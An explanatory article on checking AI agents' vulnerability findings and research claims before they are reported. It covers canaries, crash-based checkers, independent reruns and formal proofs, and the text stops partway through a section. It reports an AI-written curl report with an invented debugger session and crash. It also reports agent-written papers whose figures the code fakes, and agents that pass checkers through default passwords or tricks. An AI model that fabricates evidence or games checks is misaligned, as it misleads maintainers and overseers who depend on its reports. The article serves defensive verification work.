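# Reproducing AI agents' claims before they are reported

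## What it means to reproduce an agent's claim

Reproduction before report means withholding an AI agent's claim until someone or something other than the agent has repeated the steps that should establish it. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, reading files, running commands, looking at the output and choosing its next step. Security teams use agents to search software for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit. Researchers use them to run experiments and write up the results. In both fields, agents now produce claims faster than people can check them, and some of the claims are wrong, including a few that describe events that never took place.

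One of these reports reached the curl project in May 2025. curl is a data transfer tool with billions of installations, and Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, still shows the report to audiences as an example of AI "slop". His slides of 6 October 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, list its faults: the function that the reporter blamed does not exist, the crash does not happen, and the session in gdb, a debugger, is made up, as are the register contents (the values in the processor at the moment of the crash).

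According to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), the reporter claimed a "novel exploit" in how curl 8.13.0 handles HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's transfer protocol, and the submission looked credible enough that Stenberg lost a good deal of time to it. The submission, *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (2025), by the user evilginx, contains code for a malicious server, a launch script and a debugger command that should stop at a named function. The crash appears under the heading "Expected Output", and apparently nobody had run the commands to check that prediction. Anyone who built curl and followed the instructions would have found no such function and no crash.

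According to the same slides, the rate of invented reports at curl was low by October 2026, but well-made reports were arriving in large numbers. The well-made reports also need checking, which takes longer.

### From candidate to report

A pipeline that reproduces claims before reporting them has six stages: a candidate, evidence from the agent, a clean environment, independent execution, a verdict and a report.

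A candidate is a claim that nothing outside the agent has yet checked. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) used agents to look for flaws in operating systems, drivers, firmware and web applications. Their agents survey the target, narrow the search to likely kinds of flaw and write hypotheses. Most of the hypotheses about Windows drivers were false. In one piece of firmware, the agent reported blank encryption keys in the Bluetooth code as a vulnerability. It withdrew the claim only after captured traffic showed that the device's configuration never activates that code.

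Next the agent supplies evidence that somebody else can execute. In security this is usually a proof of concept, an input or script that triggers the flaw. In research it is the code, the data, the logs and the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). Part of this evidence is often missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of 24 AI scientists (systems that propose, run and write up experiments with little or no human help), found that 83% came with released code but only 38% with seeds or execution traces. Evidence can also be complete but fail to support the claim. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, examined a script for a known flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. The script, which contains the comment "simulate vulnerability", calls an OpenSSL function with an empty value, and this crashes every version of the library, including those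 where the flaw has been fixed.

The third element is the environment, which should be a fresh machine or container with nothing left over from the agent's session. An engineer or a separate agent may build it. *Antiproof* (2026) requires its environment-building agent to run the real project, never a toy reimplementation, to keep the vulnerable version, and to test the set-up only with harmless inputs. The risk is that the copy differs from real installations in a way that affects the result. Bajaj and colleagues encountered this problem with web applications. Their agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 applications, each with a proof of concept that the agents had run against a local copy they had set up themselves. The researchers still found many false positives, and some of the flaws were exploitable only under test conditions.

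Then a person or program other than the agent runs the evidence. An agent that confirms its own finding can get it wrong. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk from the security company XBOW, Dolan-Gavitt described an agent that made a quoting mistake in a command and read the password file of its own machine instead of the target's. Often the failure at this stage is simpler, and the evidence doesn't run. Chen got 10 of 18 published artifacts from research on security agents to complete their workflow on a clean machine, and an eleventh after installing missing software.

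A verdict must be based on what the observed behaviour establishes. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (2026) requires the proof of concept for a security claim to trigger the flaw on the vulnerable version, leave observable evidence such as leaked data, and fail on a patched version. The last requirement would have exposed the OpenSSL script at once. One of Chen's cases involved the opposite mistake. The attack on the logging library Log4j worked, but the script recorded a failure because it was looking for a marker file that nothing had created. Practitioners disagree about whether an ordinary program (a checker), a second model, or a human expert should give the verdict. A checker may look for a secret string planted in the target (a canary).

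The gate is the rule that no claim is reported until it passes. The maintainer, the person responsible for the software, then has to sort the incoming reports into real, unreal, duplicate and unimportant, which Stenberg says takes hours to days per report. A claim can pass every earlier stage and still waste the maintainer's time, because the behaviour is real but intended. Dolan-Gavitt notes that many web applications for home storage devices deliberately let users read any file on the server.

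### Rerun, replication and audit

"Reproduction" covers several activities, and each catches different errors.

A rerun executes the same code on the same data. Bajaj and colleagues did this when they ran an agent's proof of concept against a deployed copy of the application and observed the result. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues built a tool in which a coding agent executes the experiments behind an AI-written paper and compares the output with the published figures. Recomputing a result from stored outputs takes less work and is easily mistaken for a rerun. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) explains that replaying retained evidence checks a recorded computation without running a new experiment. Its own fresh executions revealed that one paper states a parameter value which its released code does not use.

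A replication tests the same claim with new data, new random seeds or newly written code. In security, a researcher may trigger the flaw by hand instead of running the agent's script, as Bajaj and colleagues did for some of their web findings. In machine learning, replication usually means that a different team writes its own implementation, which is slow. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) cites one such attempt in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. The choice of seed and the scale of the rewards changed how large the reported improvements looked.

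An audit compares the work described in a report with what the code, data and logs record. Chen audited 102 test cases from a project that used language models to reproduce known flaws. Each case had a folder labelled with a CVE number, the public identifier of a vulnerability. In 58 cases, the script inside carried a different number. These were not all labelling errors. One folder for a flaw in the TensorFlow library held a script that triggered a different TensorFlow flaw, so running it would have caused a crash without reproducing the flaw named on the folder.

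An AI-written conference submission reported a success rate of 85.5%, defined as the share of episodes in which the system reached its goal. The *FABSCORE* audit found that the evaluation script set a base rate of 0.85 and added random noise, so a rerun would have returned something close to 85%. *FABSCORE* counts any such mismatch between paper and code as a fabrication, and by that measure about a fifth of the claims in 144 AI-written papers were fabrications.

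Reviewers can combine audits with recomputation. In *HydroMind*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave one agent four open questions about modelling rivers and let it make all the research decisions. For every claim that one model was better than, worse than or similar to another, they recomputed the difference from the agent's own predictions and read the code to check whether it had compared the two models named in the claim. With the agent's ordinary tools, 7 of 23 claims failed one of these tests. With modelling tools that stored the settings and predictions of every run, 4 of 20 failed. When the agent also had to write down a research design and record each change to it, 2 of 41 failed. The numbers are small and come from a single agent, but the language model was the same throughout, so better records seem to make claims more reliable as well as easier to check.

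An agent's records need to tie each figure to the run that produced it. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 256 numbers from 18 agent-written papers. Roughly four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist somewhere in the agent's files, but they belonged to a different experiment, metric or run.

Different fields have used "reproducibility" and "replicability" with opposite meanings. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for consistent results from the same data and code, and "replicability" for consistent results from newly collected data. The computing society ACM used the two words the other way round until its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped them. A paper with a "replicated" badge from before the change may therefore only have had its original code run again.

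### Ways a check can be independent

A check can be independent of the agent in one respect and depend on it in all the others. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) breaks a repeated experiment into elements that may stay the same or change, among them the investigators, the implementation, the hardware and the data. For an agent's claims, five differences matter:

- A different operator. Somebody other than the agent runs the commands and sees the output first-hand. This alone would have disposed of the curl report.
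- A different environment. The evidence runs on a machine that the agent did not set up, which exposes flaws that depend on test settings or leftover files.
- A different model. If a language model does the checking, it is better that it did not write the claim. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, found that models accept their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even in a fresh session with the author's identity hidden.
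- Different code. A new script, or a new calculation of the same metric, does not inherit a mistake in the agent's version.
- Different data. New seeds, new samples or a new target show whether the result was an accident of the first set.

Opening a new session with the same model changes little. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text and had models look for them. Reviewers in a fresh session scored 28.6% on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, compared with 27.1% for reviewers in the session that had written the material. The difference was not statistically significant.

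The web findings of Bajaj and colleagues show why it helps to ask about each item separately. Human researchers carried out the final review, but they deployed the applications from files that the agents had generated and ran proofs of concept that the agents had written, so a wrong assumption in either could carry over into the check. The researchers caught such cases by reading the code and logs. For some findings they also patched the suspect code and reran the proof of concept to see whether the effect disappeared. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) states the point as a rule for science: a claim should be trusted only after it survives tests on evidence that the agent did not control.

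### False positive rate and precision

People often confuse two measures of how well a check keeps out false claims. The false positive rate is the share of false claims that pass, while precision is the share of passed claims that are true. These measures have different denominators, so they aren't interchangeable.

In 30 cases where a script had produced some sign of a flaw, Chen reran the script on a patched version of the software. The sign disappeared in 10 cases, as it should if the flaw had caused it, and persisted in the other 20. The table compares these results with the scripts' own built-in announcements that the vulnerability had been triggered.

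| | Script announced the flaw | Script did not |
|---|---|---|
| Sign vanished on the patched version | 6 | 4 |
| Sign persisted on the patched version | 11 | 9 |

The false positive rate is 11 out of 20, or 55%. Precision is 6 out of 17, or 35%. All the cases come from one project, so the percentages are weak evidence about other people's scripts.

The rates at which a check passes true and false claims depend only on the check, but its precision, the share of passed claims that are true, also depends on how many of the claims it is given are true. If only one in 100 claims were true, the same scripts would still pass 60% of the true claims and 55% of the false ones, but precision would drop to about 1%.

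Precision also doesn't measure how many true claims a check fails to certify. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that traces numbers in a paper back to the agent's result files. Human annotators judged 78 of the 85 claims it certified to be traceable, a precision of 92%. It reached that precision by certifying only about a quarter of the claims, and most of the rest were traceable too. A cruder test, which checks only whether the number appears anywhere in the files, passes 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers.

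Security writers often call precision the "true positive rate". In statistics, that term means the share of true claims that pass (60% in Chen's table), so a figure with that label is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of.

### Why rare flaws make most positives wrong

Dolan-Gavitt uses a medical example to explain the problem. In the example, one person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test gives the right answer for 99% of people who have it and 99% of people who do not. A person who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having the disease.

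Counting heads makes it plain. Among a million people, 100 have the disease, and the test flags 99 of them. The other 999,900 are healthy, and the test wrongly flags 1% of them, which is 9,999 people. That makes 10,098 positives, of which 99 are correct. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

P(ill | positive) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) = 0.000099 / 0.010098 ≈ 0.0098

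The false positive rate and the precision are both about 1% here, which is a coincidence. If half the people had the disease, the false positive rate would still be 1%, but the precision would be 99%.

Like a doctor who screens everybody, an agent that hunts for vulnerabilities checks function after function and request after request, and nearly all of them are sound. It is also easy to rerun. In one campaign, XBOW had its agents attack each target 100 times for each of several kinds of flaw. Every further attempt can produce another false alarm, while the number of real flaws in the target stays the same.

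The figure of 1 in 10,000 is an illustration, and nobody has measured it for agents. The share of true candidates reaching a gate should be higher, since the agent has already discarded the places that looked harmless. For research claims, the share can be much higher. In the *HydroMind* experiment, 16 of 23 claims held up even under the weakest set-up, and a 99% accurate test applied to claims like those would be right about nearly everything it passed. For vulnerabilities at 1 in 10,000, a test that catches 99% of real flaws could pass only about one false claim in 91,000 if nine in ten of its positives are to be correct. A canary can meet that standard because an agent has practically no chance of guessing a long random string, but a language model's opinion of its own finding is far less reliable.

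Repeating the test helps only if the repeats don't all make the same mistakes. If a second test of the same quality errs independently of the first, a claim that passes both is right about half the time, and a claim that passes three such tests is right 99% of the time. If the second test makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, a claim that passes both is still right only 1% of the time. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) assumes that repeated checks by one model, or by models of one family, share blind spots, so every check tends to accept certain kinds of wrong answer. Using a different model reduces this overlap but doesn't remove it. The paper cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which, on one leaderboard of mostly multiple-choice questions, two models that both erred picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

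## The view that a program, not a model, should confirm every finding

A language model that only reads code reports many flaws that do not exist. Letting it run commands, so that it can try each attack on a live system first, does not always prevent false reports. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Dolan-Gavitt described an agent that ran a real command, read its own machine's password file, and reported a break-in that had not happened. The mistake was hard to spot from the output because the password file of one Linux machine looks much like that of another.

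Dolan-Gavitt's answer was to have the agent look for the flaw and submit evidence, then have a program with no AI in it check the evidence and decide whether the flaw is real. When XBOW simply asked a model whether a finding was real, the false positive rate was very high.

The split also uses what agents do well. A conventional scanner sends a fixed list of attacks, so it can fail on a site that requires input in an unusual encoding. An agent can notice the encoding and adapt its request. The checker can stay simple because it only has to detect the result, and XBOW can use one checker for the same type of flaw on thousands of applications.

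Dolan-Gavitt limited this view to current models, concluding in the talk that models cannot "(yet)" be trusted to validate their own findings. The talk mentions a reason for the "yet": Google and OpenAI had just reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad with models that checked their own work.

### Checks that need access to the target

For the most reliable checks, the tester must plant a canary in the target beforehand. XBOW uses a random identifier in a fixed frame. A standard identifier has about 5 × 10^36 possible values, too many to guess. A canary also shows which machine the agent attacked. The agent with the password file could not have produced a canary, because its own machine didn't contain one.

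A canary can prove different flaws depending on where the tester puts it. For flaws that let an attacker read files or run commands, XBOW puts it in a file on the server's disk, outside the folders that the web server publishes. For SQL injection, in which an attacker's text reaches the database as a command, XBOW puts the canary in the database. Server-side request forgery lets an attacker make the server fetch an address of the attacker's choosing. To test for it, XBOW attaches a small web server to the target's internal network and puts the canary there, where only the target should be able to reach it.

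An agent found a forgery flaw of this kind in Apache Druid, an analytics database. Druid built an internal address by joining pieces of text, one of which an attacker could control. The agent used this to make Druid fetch the page with the canary.

A script can plant all of these canaries, so they suit scanning open-source software in bulk. For flaws in who may see what inside an application, a person has to choose where to hide the canaries, typically in another user's private profile fields, hidden resources or administrator-only pages. XBOW used hand-planted canaries to find a way around the permission checks in Redmine, a project management system. Planting them by hand is slow, so Dolan-Gavitt recommends it for close study of a single target.

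### Checks that work from outside

Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reports of flaws. The outsiders can't plant files on the company's servers, so their checkers have to rely on what any visitor could observe.

For cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's script in somebody else's browser, the agent submits a web address. If the flaw appears only after login, it also submits the state of a logged-in browser. The checker opens the address in a headless browser, one that a program controls without a screen. It watches for a dialog box with an agreed message and confirms that the dialog came from the target's site, since anybody can make one appear on their own page. For open redirects, flaws that let an attacker use a trusted link to send visitors elsewhere, the checker's browser must start on the target's site and end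 up on a domain that XBOW has named in advance.

SQL injection often produces nothing visible, so XBOW measures time. It asks the agent for two requests, one that should make the database pause for one second and one that should make it pause for five. The checker sends both requests itself. If the site normally takes L seconds to respond, the difference between the two response times is

(L + 5) − (L + 1) = 4 seconds

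The site's own speed cancels out, so a site that is merely slow gives a difference near zero. Only a large change in network delay between the two requests could be mistaken for the flaw.

The check for cache poisoning also compares responses. Many sites keep copies of their pages in a shared cache, and some flaws let an attacker store an error page there, which other visitors then receive. The checker sends a normal request ten times and discards any page whose responses vary. It then sends the agent's altered request, which should produce an error, and requests the page again without the alteration. If the error comes back, the cache has stored it. A random element in each request keeps real visitors from receiving the stored error.

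Some flaws are harder to confirm without a canary. XBOW describes its outside checks for file reading, command execution, SQL injection and request forgery as heuristic, with somewhat more false positives. The designer of such a check has to risk either accepting false findings or rejecting true ones. A check that requires a request that returns the server's password file will accept some false findings, while one that requires a script that can fetch any file by name will reject some true ones, such as flaws that expose only certain files. Agents also found several ways to pass the browser check without finding a flaw, which is much harder with a canary.

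### The Docker Hub scan

Docker Hub is a public library of software packages, called images. Anyone can download an image and run it on their own machine, so a tester can freely plant canaries in it. XBOW collected data on about 25 million repositories there and ranked them by how likely they were to be realistic web applications. The ranking used downloads, stars, the date of the last update and the size of the image. It also used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge whether the project looked mature and whether the planned attacks made sense against it. A mistake by the model does little harm at this stage, because it wastes computing time but doesn't produce a false report.

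The counts in Dolan-Gavitt's diagram of the pipeline fall from 39,096 to 2,804. XBOW planted canaries in the images and had its agents repeatedly attempt file reading, command execution, cross-site scripting and request forgery, as well as SQL injection where the application used a database.

The agents found shortcuts in the set-up. Many images come with a default password, and unless XBOW changed it, agents "solved" the target by logging in as the administrator. They were also good at exploiting internal services on network ports that did not need to be open. In these cases the agent had obtained the canary, so the checker was right, but the result didn't reveal a flaw in the software. The person who builds the environment has to make sure that an agent can reach the canary only by exploiting such a flaw.

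By the time of the talk, XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities, of which 22 had CVE numbers and most of the others were waiting for one. XBOW had yet to report about 650 more findings. According to Dolan-Gavitt, the hardest part to automate was tracking down maintainers and sending them reports. In one case, an agent found that attackers could read any file through a demonstration program of MapProxy, a map server, and the program was running on real hosts on the internet. The maintainers had not replied after 90 days.

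Reflected cross-site scripting, in which the malicious script travels in the link, made up 46% of the reported vulnerabilities. A browser check can confirm this flaw, as well as stored cross-site scripting and open redirects, and the three together made up 61%. One report, less than 1% of the total, was of SQL injection. The scan is therefore better evidence for the browser checks than for canaries. The scan doesn't measure precision, since most CVE numbers were still pending, but it does show that a small company can produce executable evidence for hundreds of findings.

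### Crashes as evidence

Memory errors need a different signal because languages such as C and C++ let a program read or write beyond the memory reserved for a piece of data, often with no visible effect. A sanitizer exposes these errors by adding checks to the program when a developer compiles it. AddressSanitizer, the best known, marks the memory around each reserved block as off limits and stops the program with an error report as soon as it touches that memory. The checker runs the program on the agent's input and looks for that report.

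Desai, Shafiuzzaman and colleagues (2026) built an agent around this signal in *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation*. One of their test cases is a flaw in GNU Binutils, a set of tools for handling compiled programs. A function that decodes instructions for the TIC30 chip copies a fixed number of characters, even when the space for them is smaller. Inputs that specify the wrong chip go to the decoder for a related chip, the TIC4X, and don't cause a crash. After each failed attempt, the agent receives a list of the code that ran. The list showed that the agent had never reached the faulty function, so it corrected the chip setting, and the next input triggered the error.

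With the open model DeepSeek 3.2, the system produced a crashing input for 64.6% of 203 known vulnerabilities. It also found 32 vulnerabilities that still crashed the program after the official patch. A sanitizer crash is good evidence of a memory error in either version, but it doesn't show that the error is the one in the original report.

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, used crashes as the standard of evidence in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and fix flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as a flaw that enables a "harness-reachable crash". A harness is a small program that feeds input data into the project's code. The software was written in C or Java. Ordinary memory errors can't occur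 in Java, so a tool called Jazzer turned certain dangerous actions into crashes during fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs to see if it fails. The organisers planted flaws in some projects, but DARPA also gave points for real flaws that nobody had known about.

The competition's software checked that each submission was complete and then verified it automatically, and the organisers audited submissions after the round. In some challenges, the system received a proposed change to the code and had to find flaws that the change introduced or exposed. An input then had to crash the program with the change but not without it, which ruled out inputs that would have crashed the program anyway.

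Theori, a security company whose system reached the final, summarises the scoring. A proof of vulnerability, meaning an input that causes a crash, was worth 2 points and a patch 6. Systems also received reports from code-scanning tools, some of them false, and earned 1 point for each report they assessed correctly. Every submission lost value over time, falling to half its points at the deadline. Faulty or duplicate patches reduced a multiplier on the score.

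Crashing inputs were worth more to a team than their 2 points. Trail of Bits, the security company that finished second, explains in *AIxCC finals* (2025) that a patch with a proof of vulnerability earned much more than a patch alone. A team could also use a crashing input to show that a rival's patch was incomplete, which lowered the rival's accuracy. The final had 48 challenges from 23 projects, and Trail of Bits (2025) reports that its system found 28 vulnerabilities and successfully applied 19 patches.

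DARPA's definition made automatic scoring possible, but it meant that an input that merely stops a program counted as much as one that would give an attacker control of the machine. Flaws that no harness could reach didn't count, and the guide lists challenges without a harness under unscored research.

### Triggering a bug and using it

*Antiproof* distinguishes two kinds of evidence that people usually group together as proofs of concept. A proof of vulnerability shows that software violates a security property when tested in isolation, for example in a harness with a sanitizer. A proof of exploitability shows that an attacker gains a new ability on a realistic installation, such as running code, reading files or bypassing the login.

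Many flaws can be proven to exist but not proven to be exploitable. The harness may run with privileges that no attacker would have. The operating system may block the attack, or the flaw may be too small to exploit by itself, such as a read that goes one byte too far.

The second kind suits web applications, because a checker can inspect the application after the attack. *AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of check to confirm reports from other tools or people. The system starts with a suspected type of flaw, a location in the source code and a running copy of the application. One agent plans, a second reads the code and a third sends requests to the application. After each attempt, a separate evaluator that takes no part in the planning tests whether the attack had its intended effect. If it did, another component writes the report.

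In one case, the suspected flaw was in a WordPress plug-in that handles user registration. The agents' first attempt to register as an administrator failed. They read more of the code, found that the form needed a one-time token and several more fields, and tried again. The evaluator then checked whether the new account had administrator rights.

AXE confirmed 12 of 40 known critical flaws in web applications, or 30%, within five runs. A single agent with the same information confirmed 17.5%, and systems without the source code or the report confirmed 10%. All these figures come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so they are a poor guide to what agents can confirm today. All 40 flaws were real, so Sajadi and colleagues treat a failure to confirm a flaw as a reason to review it manually.

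They also followed the 12 written reports step by step in a fresh environment, and 11 worked. In the other case, the attack had succeeded and the log contained the right commands, but the model that wrote the report had added steps that did not fit. A gate therefore needs to test the instructions the maintainer will receive as well as the agent's original session.

Outside the benchmark, the researchers ran a code scanner on Letta, a platform for AI agents. It produced 122 warnings, and they gave AXE the nine that concerned dynamic code execution. AXE produced working attacks for four. Three of these exploited the same known flaw from different starting points, and the fourth exploited a flaw without a CVE number that the developers had already removed from the latest version. The researchers inspected the other five warnings by hand and found no way for an attacker to reach the flagged code.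 Nine warnings are too few to estimate precision, but the case shows that several confirmed findings can be the same flaw, so someone still has to identify duplicates.

### How Antiproof checks an attacker's ability

*Antiproof* requires both kinds of proof. In its first stage, rules written by a language model scan the code and flag anything suspicious. For each candidate, an agent then builds a test environment in which the program crashes if it violates the property in question. Sanitizers trigger the crash for memory errors. For other flaws, the system inserts assertions, which are statements that stop the program when a condition fails.

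In the next stage the agent attacks a full installation over the network. A small checker sets up a challenge with a fresh secret, and the checker differs according to the ability that the agent is trying to prove:

| Ability to prove | What the checker prepares | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | A script that writes the secret to a file when executed | The secret is in the file |
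| Reading files | A file that contains the secret | The agent returns the secret |
| Writing files | A secret, which it gives to the agent | The secret is in the specified file on the target |
| Making the server send requests | A listener on the network, and a secret for the agent | The listener receives the secret from the target and not from the agent |
| Getting past the login | A proxy that returns the secret when a request reaches a protected page without a login | The secret is in the agent's output |
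| Disabling the service | A health check and a time limit | The target crashes, stops responding or never finishes |

The fourth row deals with the same kind of mix-up as XBOW's password file, because a connection to the listener would prove nothing about the target if the agent itself had made it.

The paper defines each checker as a function O_C(E, π), which returns 1 if the proof π demonstrates the ability C in the environment E, and 0 otherwise. A result of 1 therefore applies only to the environment tested, and another proof might still succeed after a 0.

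The researchers reviewed each checker and each installation by hand and could reuse both for many candidates, so they didn't have to judge every finding. The checker for running code covers nine of the ten types of flaw that attackers exploited most in 2025, according to a US government catalogue. Crash environments can't be reviewed once and reused, because the system builds a new one for every candidate. A language model reviews them for consistency and realism, so a proof of vulnerability still depends partly on a model's judgement.

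The system detected 64 of 66 known vulnerabilities with GPT-5.5. The same model found 37 on average when the researchers only asked it to look for flaws, with a limit of 30 minutes per target. They then scanned 50 widely used open-source projects with 136 million lines of code. The rules flagged 17,574 candidates, of which 1,212 had an accepted proof of vulnerability, and 510 proofs of exploitability passed. The scan cost $2,828, or about $5.50 for each proof of exploitability.

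More than half of the findings that passed a crash check were therefore not shown to be exploitable, and the proportion varied widely between projects. In FreeBSD, an operating system, 180 proofs of vulnerability led to 3 proofs of exploitability, so a team that relied on crashes alone would have sent the maintainers 180 reports. In Fluent Bit, a program that collects logs, 87 led to 1. The figures were 49 out of 56 for vLLM, which runs language models on servers, and 22 out of 22 for KServe, which does a similar job. One likely reason is that an attacker often needs several further flaws to exploit a memory error deep in an operating system, but needs no others to exploit a web service that executes whatever it receives.

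The researchers selected 100 findings for manual review and disclosure, and had received 12 CVE numbers by the time they wrote the paper. They measured recall, cost and the number of accepted proofs, but not what fraction of the 510 were genuine. Their claim that the checkers accept only genuine attacks depends on the review of the environments.

### When the claim is that no flaw exists

One successful attack is enough to show that a program has a flaw, but failed attacks can't show that it has none, because there are too many possible inputs to try. There are about 10^24 possible inputs of just ten bytes. A machine-checked proof can cover every possible input. Somebody states a property in a formal language, a person or a model writes a proof, and a proof checker such as Rocq or Lean confirms that every step follows from the rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, and anybody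 can run the check again. This is the extreme case of relying on a program to confirm a finding, since a model may write millions of lines of proof that no human ever reads.

Until recently such proofs took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The project converted each library's existing fuzz tests, which pass generated data to the library and check whether it crashes, into formal specifications. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines of Rocq, and work on them uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat,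 a library that reads XML files.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each of 239 test programs exits normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The proofs hold in a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

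The proofs cover only the code that the test programs call, so functions outside the tests may still have flaws. They do not cover larger inputs or programs that run several threads at once. They apply to the machine code for RISC-V, while most servers and desktop computers have x86 processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code from the same source. If the model of the processor or the operating system is wrong, a real machine may behave differently. A library that returns a wrong answer without crashing still satisfies the property, unless an assertion in the test catches the error. Proving that answers are correct requires a stronger specification. OpenNET mentions one such proof from the same project, which shows that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows the published standard.

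Other groups have since dealt with some of these gaps. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof for a complete Linux program on a 64-bit x86 processor, including its standard C library. Although x86 is harder to model than RISC-V, Leip considers compiled code worth the effort because a proof about the compiled program, unlike one about its source code, doesn't depend on the compiler having no bugs.

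People still have to check the statement of the property and the model of the machine. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report that Google's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof about the code that implements the Signal messaging protocol. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that readers have to trust, or one line for every 250 lines of proof. That is far less to read, but most maintainers still could not check that much specialised notation. A human guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean checked it against the approved version.

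An error in those lines is serious, because the proof checker can't detect it. Tolmach and Klaus make this point in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) about developers who ask an AI model to formalise their code and then prove it correct. They agree that the exercise finds real bugs, but a checked proof is only about its own specification and model of the code. If the same AI agent wrote all three, somebody else needs to confirm that the model matches the actual program and that the specification states the properties its users need.

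Errors can remain in a program that has been proved correct. Ten agents built a compression program called lean-zip and proved it correct in Lean with no human help, according to the blog kirancodes.me. A tester then used Claude to look for failures. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) reports that 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the application code. The tester did find two bugs, both in parts that the proofs did not cover. One was in the runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program relies on.

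### Flaws without a mechanical sign

Dolan-Gavitt's talk has "zero false positives" in its title, but its slide on limitations describes an exception. Storage devices that deliberately let users read any file also reveal their canaries, and the checker can't distinguish this intended access from a flaw. *Antiproof* has the same problem with attacks that a project considers outside its responsibility. It has a language model describe what each project means to defend against and ranks findings by that description, so the process again depends partly on a model's judgment. The project's own judgment doesn't settle the matter either, because maintainers sometimes dismiss flaws that attackers are already using.

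A program can also miss real flaws in access control, because they look like normal operation. Suppose a customer changes the number in a web address and sees somebody else's invoice. The server has returned a well-formed page without crashing or running any foreign code. The page is a flaw only because the invoice belongs to another customer, and a program can't determine that from the response unless it has data on who owns each invoice. Dolan-Gavitt lists these flaws, along with errors in an application's business logic, as inherently hard to validate automatically.

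Hand-planted canaries help with some of them. A tester can create two accounts, hide a canary in one and let the agent attack from the other. Dolan-Gavitt's rule of thumb is that this works for flaws that expose confidential information. If a shop lets customers apply the same discount twice, nothing secret leaks, so a tester would need a check that encodes the shop's discount rules. *Antiproof* likewise relies on experts to write and review a new checker whenever the damage doesn't fit one of its six abilities. Dolan-Gavitt suggests that agents might one day plant the canaries for business-logic flaws themselves, but then a model would be deciding what the application is supposed to keep secret.

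## The view that a second model or a human expert can confirm findings

The main argument for letting a model or a person do the checking is that some real flaws, including errors in business logic, have no mechanical sign. A shop that protects its passwords with an outdated algorithm, for example, doesn't crash or leak a canary, so a team that relies on those signs will miss the flaw.

Models have also improved since 2025, when XBOW found them too unreliable to judge findings. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic, used the company's coding agent to find several remotely exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel. "I have never found one of these in my life ..." Carlini told a security conference in 2026. Finding a flaw and judging a claim about one are different tasks, but both depend on working out what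 unfamiliar code does.

A reviewer can also weigh facts that a checker ignores. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, describes tests that the model GPT-5.5-Cyber set up for zlib, a compression library. One test crashed a function, and a checker that looks for crashes would probably have accepted this as a flaw. The model worked out that the crash needed an unrealistic state, which the program using the library would have to create itself, and that an attacker probably couldn't cause it.

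### Fresh sessions and different models

The simplest design gives the claim to a new session of the same model. Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, started this way. Its *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes about 450 lines of instructions that guided agents through an audit of one code repository. "Harness" here means the software that coordinates the agents, not a fuzzing harness. After the agents had searched the code and tried to disprove each other's findings, a new agent compared every surviving finding with the source code.

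The fresh agent received the claim and did not have to find the flaw again. This makes sense because requiring a second, separate search to find the same flaw would reject many real ones. Cloudflare noticed that a single run finds only about half of the bugs that several runs find together. The weakness of the design is that the model still has the same blind spots in a new session, even though the first session's assumptions are gone. In Song's experiment with planted errors, using a new session had almost no benefit.

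Cloudflare now uses one model to find flaws and a different model to judge them. When it runs several models on the same code, each finds a different set of bugs, which suggests they overlook different things. But they may still accept the same false claims.

### Agents told to disprove a finding

A reviewer that only has to say whether a finding looks right can easily go along with a plausible explanation. Cloudflare therefore gives its reviewer the task of proving the finding wrong. The process has six steps:

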